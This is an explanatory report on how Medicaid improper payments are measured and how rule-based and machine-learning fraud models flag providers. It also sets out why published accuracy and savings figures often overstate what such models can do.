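# Does AI-based fraud detection reduce improper Medicaid billing? The evidence on detection and savings

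## What counts as improper Medicaid billing, and how is it measured?

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes in the United States. Each state runs its own version under federal rules and splits the cost with the federal government. Doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and home care agencies submit claims for the care they say they gave, and the programme usually pays based on the claim alone. Because some claims are mistaken or dishonest, states and the federal agency that oversees them, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), increasingly use software to flag suspicious ones. Some of this software uses machine learning. Whether it reduces improper billing depends partly on how improper billing is measured, and the official measure includes much that billing software could not affect while omitting much that it could.

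### How the money moves

Under fee-for-service, the state pays each claim itself. For example, after a home care agency sends an aide to a patient for two hours, it submits a claim with the patient's identity, the date, a service code, the number of units (often 15-minute blocks) and its own provider number. The state's payment system checks the claim against edits, which are fixed rules that automatically deny or hold certain claims, such as one for more than 24 hours of care in a day. If the claim passes, the state pays. The agency keeps the care plan, visit notes and signed timesheet, and the state sees them only if it asks.

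Under managed care, the state pays an insurer a fixed sum per member per month, called the capitation payment, and the insurer pays the agency. The insurer therefore pays for a false claim first. The state may bear some of the cost later if past spending is used to set the next capitation rates.

The federal government reimburses each state for part of its Medicaid spending. A formula sets the federal share at half or more for ordinary medical care, and higher for poorer states. Federal spending in the latest national audit was about $611 billion, of which $375 billion (61%) went through managed care.

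### Improper, wasteful, abusive, fraudulent

An improper payment is one that the programme should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount. This is close to the definition in *Payment Integrity* (2026) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Federal reporting rules add a category of "unknown" payments, which HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, describes as payments with too little documentation to tell whether they were proper. Medicaid's official improper payment rate includes both categories, and unknown payments make up most of it.

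The home care agency can illustrate each label. If the aide visited but the agency has lost the timesheet, the payment is improper even though the patient received care. If a clerk mistakenly enters twelve units for a visit that lasted eight, the result is an overpayment. Waste is spending that buys nothing useful, such as visits that continue after the patient has recovered because nobody has updated the care plan. Payments for those visits may still be proper, since the plan authorises them. Abuse is billing that departs from sound business or medical practice and costs the programme money, without proof of intent to deceive. An example is an agency that rounds every visit up to the next full hour. Fraud is deliberate deception to obtain payment, such as billing for visits the agency knows never took place.

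Different kinds of improper billing look alike on the claim form, which lists a patient, a date, a code and a number of units. Software can detect that an agency's visits always last exactly three hours, but it cannot establish why. Fraud depends on intent, so only an investigation and a legal process can establish it.

### How PERM works

CMS measures improper Medicaid payments with a sample audit called Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM). The states and the District of Columbia are split into three groups of seventeen, and federal contractors audit one group a year. For each state, they draw a random sample of payments from a twelve-month period. Sample sizes per state range from 288 to 1,782 fee-for-service claims, 38 to 200 managed care payments and 97 to 644 eligibility decisions, according to *A Look at the Medicaid Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) Program* (2026) by KFF, a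 health policy research organisation.

The checks on each sampled item depend on its component. For a fee-for-service claim, reviewers check whether the state processed it correctly and whether the provider was properly enrolled. In most cases they also do a medical review, using records the provider must submit to support the claim. For managed care they check only the state's capitation payment to the insurer. For eligibility they look in the state's files for evidence that the patient qualified. The 2025 results below come from CMS's *2025 Medicaid & CHIP Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2026).

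| Component | Items sampled | Federal spending covered | Projected improper payments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | 26,840 | $235.5 billion | $10.83 billion | 4.60% |
| Managed care | 2,981 | $375.5 billion | $0 | 0.00% |
| Eligibility | 17,986 | $611.0 billion | $27.04 billion | 4.42% |

The projected column is an extrapolation. Each sampled claim stands for many that nobody looked at, so $3.13 million of improper payments in the fee-for-service sample becomes $10.83 billion nationally. CMS adds up the components, subtracts the overlap (about $0.48 billion, for payments that failed on more than one count) and divides by total federal spending:

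(10.83 + 0 + 27.04 − 0.48) ÷ 610.99 = 6.12%

Sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.73% to 6.51%, but there is a problem with what the rate measures.

### The rate and its swings

CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) put the Medicaid improper payment rate at 6.12%, or $37.39 billion in federal money, up from 5.09% and $31.10 billion the year before. That is about a fifth of the $186 billion in improper payments that GAO counted across the federal government. Because each published rate pools three years of audits, the 2025 figure covers payments from July 2021 to June 2024. A 2026 Medicaid rate may be published soon or may already be out, since KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* (2026), a December 4 brief on the separate federal programme for older and disabled people, includes 2026 figures for Medicare.

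Over a longer period, the rate has changed far more than providers' honesty plausibly could. It was 5.8% in 2013, 14.90% in 2019 and 21.69% in 2021, then fell to 15.62%, 8.58% and 5.09% over the next three years. KFF attributes most of this to changes in the rules and the audit. Fee-for-service errors rose in the 2010s because states were slow to comply with new federal requirements for screening providers. From 2015 to 2018, the government suspended eligibility reviews and used the old figure of 3.11% instead. Stricter reviews by an outside contractor began in 2019 and drove the rate to its peak. The pandemic pause in eligibility renewals and looser provider checks then removed whole classes of error from the audit, and the rate dropped. It rose in 2025 as normal rules returned. Because the rate depends so heavily on the audit's rules, it is a poor way to detect the effect of any software.

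### What the $37 billion consists of

CMS attributes 77.17% of improper Medicaid payments to insufficient documentation, which it describes as generally not a sign of fraud or abuse. Most of the missing paperwork is the state's. The largest item, $16.74 billion, covers cases in which the state's files held too little information to tell whether the patient was eligible. Another $3.33 billion involves failures to screen providers as required or to include their national identification number on the claim. CMS identified about $8.3 billion as a definite loss, including $6.24 billion spent on people who did not qualify for the programme or the service.

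Software that reads claims could detect only a small share of improper payments. Billing errors would show up in the medical review of fee-for-service claims, which produced $6.24 billion of projected errors. About three quarters of that came from missing records: the provider sent nothing, or sent a file without the care plan, progress notes or signed timesheet. Wrong numbers of units accounted for $932 million. Procedure coding, diagnosis coding, policy violations and medically unnecessary services together added roughly $148 million. The errors other than missing records therefore total $1.08 billion, or 3% of all improper payments, and reviewers worked from medical records that claims software doesn't have to identify even these.

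A broader count would add two groups of sampled cases, bringing the share to just under 6%. In the first group, which projects to $327 million, the provider answered that the patient had not been seen that day or that the bill was a mistake. In the second, which projects to $725 million, reviewers never requested the records because a fraud investigation or lawsuit was under way. Some categories contain only a few sampled claims (nine for procedure coding), so the percentages are rough. They also exclude claims without a valid provider number, some of which a simple edit could stop.

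Improper payment rates in fee-for-service Medicaid vary widely by type of service. CMS found a rate of 0.34% for inpatient hospital care, 13.70% for mental and behavioural health services and 20.14% for home health. The home health figure is based on only 150 claims and could be anywhere from 9% to 31%.

From October 2029, according to KFF, a state whose eligibility error rate exceeds 3% will have to repay the federal money above that threshold, and missing documents will count as errors. Twelve states exceeded 3% in their latest audits. A state that wants a better PERM result therefore has more to gain from keeping its enrolment files in order than from improving its analysis of claims.

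### Why PERM is not a fraud rate

The 3% or 6% rate can overstate or understate the true extent of bad billing. CMS says that "improper payment measurement is not a measure of fraud". If an aide gave every hour of care but the agency cannot find the care plan, the payment still counts as improper. An agency that invents visits can also invent timesheets, and the claim passes if the file looks complete, because reviewers check only the documents.

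PERM has a larger gap in managed care, which accounts for 61% of federal Medicaid money. The 0.00% in the table means that states paid insurers the correct monthly amounts. PERM reviewers do not check what insurers then pay providers, so the rate cannot include bills to insurers for visits that never happened.

A state can have a low improper payment rate and still face accusations of fraud, as Minnesota did in January 2026. On January 6, CMS Administrator Mehmet Oz notified the state's governor that he would withhold $515 million a quarter in federal matching funds until the state, in his view, complied with federal requirements, according to *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026), from CCF, a health policy centre at Georgetown University. The PERM results released that month put Minnesota's error rate slightly over 2.1%. State officials pointed out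 that this was far below the national 6.1%, according to CBS News' *Federal data shows Minnesota's Medicaid program...* That comparison makes Minnesota look a little better than it should, since the seventeen states audited in that cycle had a combined rate of 2.30%. Single-cycle figures need some caution, though, because the last three eligibility rates in the CMS tables are 3.90%, 1.53% and 1.17%, and no ordinary average of them gives the published 4.42%. A low PERM rate doesn't show whether Minnesota's providers committed fraud.

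Figures for fraud itself are even less well supported. Oz has spoken of as much as $100 billion in fraud across Medicaid and other government programmes without specifying a period, according to Georgetown CCF's *Long-Standing State-Based Efforts to Combat Fraud Against Medicaid Continue to Improve*.

### Who looks for bad billing, and what becomes of a flag

Four kinds of organization do most of the monitoring and investigation of Medicaid billing. Program integrity units inside the state Medicaid agencies look for suspect billing, investigate it and refer likely fraud to law enforcement. Managed care insurers monitor the providers in their networks, and their state contracts require them to report suspected fraud. Unified Program Integrity Contractors (UPICs) are regional firms that investigate suspected fraud for CMS. Medicaid Fraud Control Units (MFCUs), which are separate from the Medicaid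 agency and receive federal funding, investigate and prosecute providers.

The MFCUs have the most visible results. In fiscal 2025, according to Georgetown CCF, they obtained 1,185 criminal convictions and 674 civil settlements and recovered $2 billion, or $4.64 for every dollar they cost to run. Personal care attendants were by far the largest group convicted of fraud. But about a third of the money, $650 million, came from one Virginia case against the consulting firm McKinsey over the marketing of opioids. No program that scans provider claims would have found that case. Insurers sent the units nearly 6,000 referrals that year, and the units opened cases from fewer than one in five of them (1,134).

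Between a software alert, or flag, and money in the state's account lie six stages, and cases drop out at every one:

- Flagged: software, a tip or an auditor marks a claim or a provider for human review.
- Reviewed: a person compares the claim with the records behind it.
- Confirmed: the reviewer finds that the payment was improper; if it was proper, the flag was a false positive.
- Demanded: the state or the insurer tells the provider to pay the money back.
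- Upheld on appeal: the demand survives the provider's challenge, whole or in part.
- Collected: the provider actually pays.

Reviewing a claim before paying it avoids the last stage, but the saving is then an estimate of what the state would otherwise have paid. Published savings figures differ so much partly because they are measured at different stages.

The numbers can fall sharply from one stage to the next. The Louisiana Department of Health reported 1,073 Medicaid fraud investigations over the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year, July 2025 to March 2026. It referred 46 cases to the state's attorney general, identified $2.8 million in improper payments and recorded about $119,000 as recovered, or roughly 4%. That percentage probably understates what the state will eventually collect, because collection can come months or years after a finding, and the "recovered" figure may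 include only money paid under restitution and court orders.

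## How does software pick out suspicious claims and providers?

Fraud detection software compares a provider's bills with, for example, written rules, the provider's past bills, other providers' bills or the records of known offenders. The fullest public list of methods is in GAO's *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026), which covers eight types of model that CMS and its contractors run on Medicare fee-for-service claims. Some are part of the Fraud Prevention System (FPS), which CMS has run since 2011, and regional contractors (UPICs) build others. The UPICs also work on Medicaid, where the same calculations are possible but the data are worse.

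| Type of model | What goes in | What comes out | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-based | Claims and a fixed limit | Claims or providers over the limit | No |
| Billing spikes | Claims over time | Sudden increases | Not necessarily |
| Geographic analysis | Addresses of providers and patients | Implausible distances | No |
| Peer-to-peer analysis | Billing by similar providers | Outliers | Not necessarily |
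| Predictive analytics | Past claims linked to fraud, and new claims | New billing that resembles past fraud | Usually |
| Unstructured machine learning | Data without fixed fields, such as free text | Unusual patterns | Yes |
| Peer network mapping | Links between providers | A map of possible collusion | Not necessarily |
| Risk scoring | Billing patterns and other information | A score for each provider | Sometimes |

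GAO labels only one of the eight types as machine learning. The other entries in the last column are inferred from what each type calculates. GAO also says that "certain models" use machine learning, but not how many. When an agency credits AI with a discovery, the flag may therefore have come from a fixed threshold. FPS runs about 250 models a day, according to CMS official Jeneen Iwugo in FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now* (2026). Her office has roughly 500 staff for the 4 to 5 million claims that arrive daily.

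### Edits and rules

Edits are the simplest method. Some Medicare edits deny claims with missing fields, and others deny services that providers should not bill together. GAO's *CMS Fraud Prevention System Uses Claims Analysis to Address Fraud* (2017) describes an FPS edit that denies doctors' claims that list the wrong place of service. Medicare pays doctors extra for office overheads, and some doctors were claiming that money for work done in surgical centres. FPS had 17 edits by the end of fiscal 2016, and they denied nearly 324,000 Medicare claims that year.

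A rules-based model also applies a fixed rule but sends its result to a person. For a home care agency, it might add up the 15-minute units billed for each aide on each day, divide by four to get hours, and list every aide with more than 24. Anyone can check the result, but the rule catches only what its author thought of, and an agency that knows the limit can avoid being listed by billing 23 hours.

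Simple rules can still flag large amounts of suspicious billing. *Medicaid Fraud War Room* (2026), a CMS fact sheet about a team the agency set up that April, describes a laboratory that repeatedly billed Medicaid for a gene test that a patient needs once in a lifetime. In 2025 the laboratory received $4.5 million for repeat tests on 520 patients, or about $8,650 per patient. Reviewers then found falsified medical records. Counting how often the test's code appeared for each patient would have exposed the pattern without machine learning.

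### Billing spikes and distances

A spike model compares a provider's latest billing with its own earlier billing. If an agency averages 2,000 hours a month for a year and then bills 6,000 in one month, the ratio is 3 and the software flags it. The best-known Medicare case involves 15 medical suppliers that suddenly billed for more than $4 billion in urinary catheters in 2023 and 2024. CMS alleges that patients neither needed nor received them.

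Spikes can also have innocent causes. An agency may take over the patients of a rival that has closed, or a bad flu season may send more people to the doctor. UPICs told GAO that health professionals help design the models to allow for such changes. But fraud can grow without causing a spike. An agency that invents enough hours to raise its billing 5% each month will bill 80% more after a year.

Geographic models calculate the distances between the addresses of a provider and its patients. An aide who supposedly visits patients 150 miles apart on the same morning deserves a closer look, though an out-of-date address can produce the same result.

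### Comparison with peers

Peer comparison requires a group of similar providers, usually in the same specialty or area, and a measure such as hours billed per patient per week. A common calculation is the standard score:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Here x is the provider's own figure, μ is the average for the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group varies. Suppose that home care agencies in a state bill an average of 18 hours per patient per week, with a standard deviation of 4, and one agency bills 32:

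z = (32 − 18) ÷ 4 = 3.5

If the software flags every score above 3, it flags this agency. But suppose the agency specialises in patients with severe paralysis, and other agencies with such patients average 29 hours with a standard deviation of 5. Compared with those agencies, its score is only 0.6. The agency's bills are the same in both calculations, so the choice of peers alone determines whether the software flags it.

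Peer comparison also works badly where cheating is common. If one in ten agencies in the state inflates its bills to around 32 hours while the rest still average 18, the group average rises to 19.4 and the standard deviation to 5.8. An agency that bills 32 hours now scores 2.2 and is not flagged. Using the median instead of the average reduces this problem, but no peer comparison can detect a practice that most of the peers share.

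### Learning from known offenders

In supervised learning, the software derives its own weights from past cases. Analysts label providers whose outcomes they know, for example 1 for a provider that CMS removed for fraud and 0 for the rest. They describe each provider with measurements, called features, and an algorithm finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The software then applies those weights to providers that nobody has investigated.

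Logistic regression is one of the simplest versions. It adds up the weighted features and converts the total, t, into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose the algorithm has learned a starting value of −6, a weight of 0.8 for each point of standard score and a weight of 1.5 for sharing an address with a provider that CMS has removed. The agency with a standard score of 3.5 that shares such an address gets t = −6 + 2.8 + 1.5 = −1.7, which gives a probability of about 15%. An average agency at an ordinary address gets 0.25%. More complex methods, such as random forests, combine the predictions of hundreds of decision trees and can detect features that matter only in combination.

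The labels are the weak point because they record only whom investigators caught, so the group marked 0 includes offenders nobody has found. A model trained on these labels will tend to flag the kinds of provider that investigators already pursue. UPICs told GAO that fraudsters switch to other services once a scheme becomes known, so the model will also become less accurate over time. CMS tracks which FPS models produce leads that end in action and updates or retires models accordingly. This removes models that waste investigators' time, but it does not reveal the fraud that every model missed.

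Medicare cases may also be poor training data for Medicaid models. One UPIC told GAO that providers who defraud Medicare often do not enrol in Medicaid at all.

### Finding outliers without labels

Unsupervised methods need no known offenders. They look for providers whose combination of features is unusual, even if each feature is unremarkable alone. One widely used method, the isolation forest, relies on the fact that random cuts separate an unusual point from the others quickly:

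1. Describe each agency with several numbers, such as hours per patient, average visit length, patients per aide and the share of visits at weekends.
2. Draw a random sample of agencies, often 256.
3. Choose one feature at random and a random cut point between its lowest and highest values, and split the sample there.
4. Keep splitting each group in the same way until every agency stands alone. The number of cuts needed to isolate an agency is its path length.
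5. Repeat with new samples to build a hundred or more of these trees, and average each agency's path length.

The software then converts the average path length, h, into a score:

s = 2^(−h ÷ c)

The constant c is the expected path length for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 agencies. An agency that takes an average of 10.2 cuts to isolate scores 0.5, which is unremarkable, while one that takes only four scores 0.76 and goes near the top of the list.

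The score measures how unusual an agency is, and many unusual agencies are honest. The only agency in a state that cares for ventilator patients around the clock would score high every month. An analyst would have to recognise the reason or add a feature that measures how ill the patients are.

### Networks of patients, owners and addresses

Network analysis treats each provider as a point and draws a line between two providers that share something, such as patients, an owner, an address or referrals. Software can compare these links with what chance would produce. Suppose two agencies each serve 100 of a county's 10,000 home care patients. If patients chose agencies independently, about one patient would appear on both lists (100 × 100 ÷ 10,000). If 40 do, the agencies may be trading patient identities, or they may be legitimately serving patients from the same hospital, with one providing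 nurses and the other aides.

Shared addresses can be just as informative. One UPIC told GAO about several non-operating hospices that had enrolled in Medicare at the same address with different suite numbers. Ownership records are less reliable because fraudsters falsify them. A Florida man whose felony record barred him from Medicare secretly ran five equipment suppliers that listed other people as owners, so a network map drawn from the enrolment forms would have shown five unrelated businesses.

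### Risk scores and the 2025 competition

A risk score combines such results into one number per provider, so that investigators know where to start. FPS produces these scores for Medicare, and the UPICs use them to sort leads. A national ranking suits some regions better than others. CMS once required its contractors to review every FPS lead above a certain score, and some spent time on schemes that were rare in their area. CMS then dropped that rule and instead required UPICs to draw 45% of new investigations from FPS, which left them free to choose among the leads.

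Many scores also account for the amount of money involved. An agency with a 15% chance of fraud and $2 million in billing has an expected loss of $300,000, while one with a 60% chance and $100,000 in billing has an expected loss of $60,000. Ranking by expected loss puts the first agency higher, although it is probably honest. A high rank can therefore reflect large billing as well as a high chance of fraud.

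The winner of CMS's 2025 competition uses a score of this kind. CMS's *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition* (2026) describes the contest, in which CMS asked for explainable machine learning, meaning that a person can inspect the reasons for a model's output. CMS received 259 proposals and gave ten finalists Medicare claims from 2022 to 2024 for a random 5% of patients. Most finalists relied on anomaly detection, clustering (grouping similar providers or claims) or network methods.

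The actuarial firm Milliman won with a model it calls a "glass box". The model measures how unusual a provider's behaviour, network and finances are and combines the results into one score, weighted by the money involved. Investigators can see how much each component added to the score. The score from the logistic regression above can be broken down in a similar way, with 2.8 points coming from the agency's hours and 1.5 from its address. For models too complex to read directly, half of the proposals used techniques such as SHAP, which splits the difference between a provider's score and the average score into a contribution from each feature. These explanations help investigators decide what to check first, but the score may still be wrong.

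Milliman data scientist Adam Hearn told GovCIO Media & Research (*CMS Uses Explainable AI to Strengthen Medicare Fraud Detection*) that models without clinical context can wrongly flag providers as fraudulent because their patients are sicker. Milliman says its approach helps distinguish these providers from fraudulent ones. Its evidence is that its model flagged providers the Justice Department was already investigating, but CMS's report does not give the number of honest providers the model flagged.

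Milliman's headline figure of $17.4 billion in "potential financial exposure" is an estimate of the total paid to the most anomalous 0.5% of providers, whether or not they did anything wrong. Those providers received $870 million in the 5% sample, and multiplying by 20 gives the national figure. The top tier contained 0.16% of providers but accounted for 21.5% of all paid claims, which suggests that a provider's size strongly affects its score.

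The finalists worked with a 5% sample of patients, which limited what they could find. If two providers share 40 patients, only about two of those patients would appear in the sample, so the finalists would miss many suspicious links between providers. GovCIO Media & Research reported that CMS will use Milliman's model, but CMS describes the competition more cautiously, as a foundation for future work.

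### What language models add

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can turn a written payment policy into a database query. Suppose a state limits personal care to 40 hours a week unless it has authorised more. The model drafts a query that adds up each patient's weekly hours and lists everyone who exceeded the limit without authorisation. An analyst checks the query, and the database runs it on every claim. The result is an ordinary rule that took less time to write. If the model leaves out an exception in the policy, the query will wrongly flag the patients that exception covers.

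Language models can also summarise medical records and explain another model's output. Several finalists in the CMS competition used language models to describe results in plain English. One team, MindPetal, gave its network data to an AI agent and asked it to act as a claims investigator. The agent's findings matched the team's earlier analysis and added new leads, but agreement between two analyses of the same data is weak evidence that either is right. The consultancy Deloitte proposes agents that gather evidence from several databases and search for conflicting payment policies, but it reports no results from a health programme.

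GAO found that neither Medicare nor the private insurers it interviewed were using generative AI, which produces new text or images, to identify potential fraud. Some interviewees worried about biased leads and invented results. Two months after GAO finished its audit, the US health department announced that it would use ChatGPT and other tools to read the annual audits that states and other recipients of federal money must file (Swenson, *The Trump administration expands its use of AI*, 2026). States that leave fraud findings unresolved could lose payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's HHS Taps AI to Up Pressure on States Over Medicaid Fraud* (2026). This programme examines how states run Medicaid and does not score providers' claims. But Swenson also says the department uses generative AI to investigate state Medicaid programmes, so GAO's finding about Medicare may not hold for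 Medicaid.

GAO warns that fraudsters may also use AI to generate false claims in bulk and fake the patient records behind them. Fake records would weaken the main check on the software's flags, which is a person reading the records.

### Claims and providers, before and after payment

Some errors are visible in a single claim. A bill for 30 hours of care in one day is wrong no matter which provider sent it. Other problems appear only when software analyzes the provider as a whole. A claim for a three-hour visit is ordinary, but 400 such visits in a month from an agency with two aides would mean that each aide worked 20 hours a day. GAO found that CMS's Medicare models generally score providers and aren't designed to determine whether a particular claim is fraudulent.

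When a provider's score is suspicious, an agency can review past claims and demand repayment. It can also hold payment on new claims until a person has read the records. Medicare must generally pay a claim within 14 to 30 days of receiving it, so flags need to come quickly. GAO reported in 2017 that contractors' own analyses used paid claims for services one or two months old, while FPS could examine claims before payment. Early flags also let investigators interview patients while they still remember whether anyone visited. In 2023, FPS and some UPICs began to analyse claims even earlier, in response to schemes that bill huge amounts and then disappear.

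Human reviewers can check only a small share of claims. They read the medical records for fewer than 1% of Medicare claims, though CMS can put all of one provider's claims under review.

### Why a score alone cannot deny a claim

CMS officials told GAO that the agency has no authority to deny a Medicare claim automatically just because software rates it as risky, and that it needs further evidence. An automated check called an edit can deny a claim that breaks a payment rule, such as a limit on how often Medicare covers a service. A 90% probability of fraud doesn't show that a claim breaks such a rule, and even if the estimate is accurate, one in ten claims with that score won't be fraudulent.

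Federal law does let CMS suspend a provider's Medicare payments if it has reliable information about an overpayment. It can also suspend them while it investigates a credible allegation of fraud, in consultation with the health department's inspector general. In practice, an investigator collects evidence after a flag and uses it to support a suspension or prepayment review, and denials follow. The private insurers that GAO interviewed also do not deny claims immediately based on analytics, so the law is probably not the only reason for caution.

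CMS has become more willing to act within these limits. Iwugo told FedScoop that before 2025 the agency's default was to avoid any action that carried legal risk, but it now weighs that risk against the money at stake. A rule that CMS proposed in November 2026 would make it easier to refuse or revoke a suspected provider's Medicare enrolment, according to *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026). Those powers apply to providers, and a power to deny individual claims based on a score would be a different step.

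### Why Medicaid is harder

CMS is now applying its Medicare approach to Medicaid, where policies and the use of billing codes differ by state. A CMS official called Medicaid policy "a lot more unwieldy" in GovCIO Media & Research's *‘One CMS’ Strategy Aims to Modernize Operations, Combat Fraud*.

In 2026 CMS misread New York's billing codes and overstated the number of people receiving personal care by about eleven times. Administrator Mehmet Oz claimed that the state's Medicaid programme had provided personal care to some 5 million people in a year, nearly three quarters of everyone enrolled. The real number was about 450,000, Fortune (2026) reported. A CMS spokesman said the agency had misidentified how New York applies its codes and had since refined its method. The error arose before any model had scored a provider, and a peer comparison across states would carry it into every score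 that used those codes.

Managed care creates gaps in the data because the state and CMS depend on insurers to send them a record of each service. When GAO searched national Medicaid data for payments to the 15 catheter suppliers, it found at least $196,000 but warned that the total might omit payments by managed care plans in certain states. Missing records make a provider's billing look smaller than it is and distort the averages for its peers.

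Each insurer also sees only part of a provider's work. If an agency bills three insurers for nine hours each of the same aide's work on one day, none of them sees more than nine hours, although the total is 27. A partnership of public and private payers that CMS helped to found pooled its members' data and identified providers whose combined bills exceeded what anyone could do in a day.

Care at home leaves little for software to cross-check. An operation usually produces separate bills from a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a hospital, and a missing one is a warning sign. A visit from an aide may produce only one claim and a timesheet that the agency keeps. For Medicaid personal care, federal law requires states to use electronic visit verification, which records when and where a visit starts and ends. Software can compare those records with the claims, but an aide and a patient who collude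 can log a visit in which the aide provides no care.

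## How accurate are the models, and how many flags are false?

Investigators need to know how likely a flag is to be right. Most studies of fraud models report other measures, and a model can score very well on those even when nearly all its flags are wrong. Almost all the research uses Medicare data, and the most direct evidence on Medicaid concerns dentists in one state.

### What the measures mean

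Comparing a model's flags with the truth sorts providers into four groups: fraudulent ones it flagged (true positives), honest ones it flagged (false positives), fraudulent ones it missed (false negatives) and honest ones it left alone (true negatives). Three common measures are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). This is the share of flags that are right.
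- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). This is the share of fraudulent providers that the model flags.
- False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives). This is the share of honest providers that the model flags.

A false positive rate of 5% means that the model flags one in twenty honest providers, but most of its flags may still be false.

Lowering the cutoff score for a flag raises recall but also the false positive rate. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this trade-off. Researchers calculate it by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff and measuring the area beneath the line. The AUC equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen fraudulent provider above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

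### Why rare fraud produces so many false flags

Suppose 100,000 providers bill a programme and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. A model catches 80% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- True flags: 0.80 × 1,000 = 800
- False flags: 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950
- Precision: 800 ÷ (800 + 4,950) = 14%

Six of every seven flags are false, because there are 99 honest providers for every fraudulent one and even a small share of them is a large number. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% makes most flags right, but only if fraud is as common as assumed:

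| Fraudulent providers per 100,000 | Recall | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.5% | 800 | 495 | 62% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.5% | 80 | 500 | 14% |

If fraud is ten times rarer, precision falls back to 14% even with the better model. Nobody knows what share of Medicaid providers commit fraud, so someone has to review a tool's flags to determine its precision, which can't be calculated from its recall and false positive rate alone.

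When fraud is rare, AUC hides large increases in false positives. Hancock, Khoshgoftaar and Johnson (2023) give an example in *Evaluating classifier performance with highly imbalanced Big Data*. A data set holds 2,000 fraudulent records and 2 million honest ones, and the model catches 1,800 of the fraudulent ones. If false positives double from 2,000 to 4,000, precision drops from 47% to 31%, but the false positive rate only rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, which hardly changes the AUC. They recommend measuring the area under a plot of precision against recall instead. This area is roughly the average precision as an investigator works down the ranked list.

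Their experiments on Medicare data showed the same divergence. Researchers often discard most of the non-fraudulent records before training, partly to save computing time. Hancock and colleagues did this until the training data held equal numbers of fraudulent and non-fraudulent records, then trained XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. On claims for doctors' services, AUC fell from 0.994 to 0.986, while the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.94 to 0.16.

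### Models trained on the federal exclusion list

The main line of research on Medicare fraud models comes from Taghi Khoshgoftaar's group at Florida Atlantic University. CMS publishes yearly summaries of what each provider billed to Medicare, but Herland and colleagues (2019) point out that these summaries don't label fraud. The group therefore takes its labels from the List of Excluded Individuals and Entities, the health department inspector general's list of everyone barred from federal health programmes. It treats providers listed for certain offences as fraudulent and all others as honest.

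The early data sets were small by current standards. Richard Bauder and colleagues used one in 2018 that had 473 fraudulent records and 759,267 others. In an earlier comparison on 2015 data, Bauder and Khoshgoftaar found that supervised models did significantly better than unsupervised ones. But a model trained on the exclusion list has an advantage when its answers are checked against the same list.

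*Data-Centric AI for Healthcare Fraud Detection* (Johnson and Khoshgoftaar, 2023) uses data for 2013 to 2019. Each record covers one provider's billing for one year. The best results came from XGBoost with 80 to 96 features per record. The paper does not report precision, but it can be calculated from the other columns of results.

| Medicare data | Records | Labelled fraudulent | AUC | Recall | False positive rate | Implied precision |
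|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' services (Part B) | 8,669,497 | 3,954 (0.046%) | 0.95 | 85% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Prescriptions (Part D) | 5,344,106 | 3,700 (0.069%) | 0.96 | 86% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Orders for medical equipment | 2,056,075 | 1,809 (0.088%) | 0.95 | 86% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

For doctors' services, the model flagged about 3,355 of the 3,954 records labeled fraudulent, along with some 371,000 others. Only one flag in 112 was correct according to the labels. The model produced about 53,000 flags a year, far more than investigators could follow up.

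Johnson and Khoshgoftaar set the cutoff at the share of fraud in the data, so the model flagged any record it gave a fraud probability above roughly 0.05%. A stricter cutoff would raise precision but miss more of the excluded providers. Even at this low cutoff, a flagged record was about 20 times as likely as a random record to belong to an excluded provider. That is useful for deciding where to look first, but it is nowhere near enough to act on.

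Johnson and Khoshgoftaar also found a flaw in the usual way of testing these models, which is to hold back some records during training and then score the model on them. A provider that billed for five years has five similar records, and a random split can put some of them in the training data and the rest in the test data. The model can then classify the test records correctly by matching them to the same provider's training records, without having learned anything about fraud. With random splits and no limit on the depth of the decision trees, AUC rose above 0.99. When the researchers kept all of a provider's records on the same side of the split, AUC peaked at 0.954 and deeper trees lowered it.

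The same flaw probably inflates the highest scores that Hancock and colleagues report, because they used ordinary splits. Their data has a separate record for every procedure or drug, so one provider may account for dozens of records. XGBoost performed best when its trees could grow 24 levels deep, which makes memorising easy. LightGBM, a related method run at nearly default settings, reached an AUC of 0.89 on doctors' services but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.07, which means precision averaged about 7% down the ranked list. The LightGBM results may be closer to what a model would achieve on providers it has never seen.

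### What the exclusion list gets wrong

All these scores measure how well a model predicts who ends up on the exclusion list, which is a poor stand-in for fraud. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar count seven grounds for exclusion as fraud, including convictions for patient abuse or neglect and loss of a medical licence. A doctor who lost a licence for drinking at work would count as fraudulent even if every bill was correct. Researchers also disagree about which grounds to count as fraud. *Characteristics of Physicians Excluded From US Medicare and State Public Insurance Programs* puts patient abuse and programme-related crimes in a separate category from fraud.

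The labels are also inaccurate about when fraud occurred. The Florida Atlantic group labels all of a provider's billing before the end of the exclusion as fraudulent. If a doctor billed honestly from 2013 to 2016 and began to cheat in 2017, the four honest years are mislabeled. Some fraud is also labeled honest. A provider that billed falsely in 2018 but was convicted in 2024 counts as honest in a study from 2023. Earlier studies missed even more offenders because they used only the current exclusion list, which omits providers whose exclusions have ended. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar added archived lists, which raised the number of known offenders from 4,355 to 5,046.

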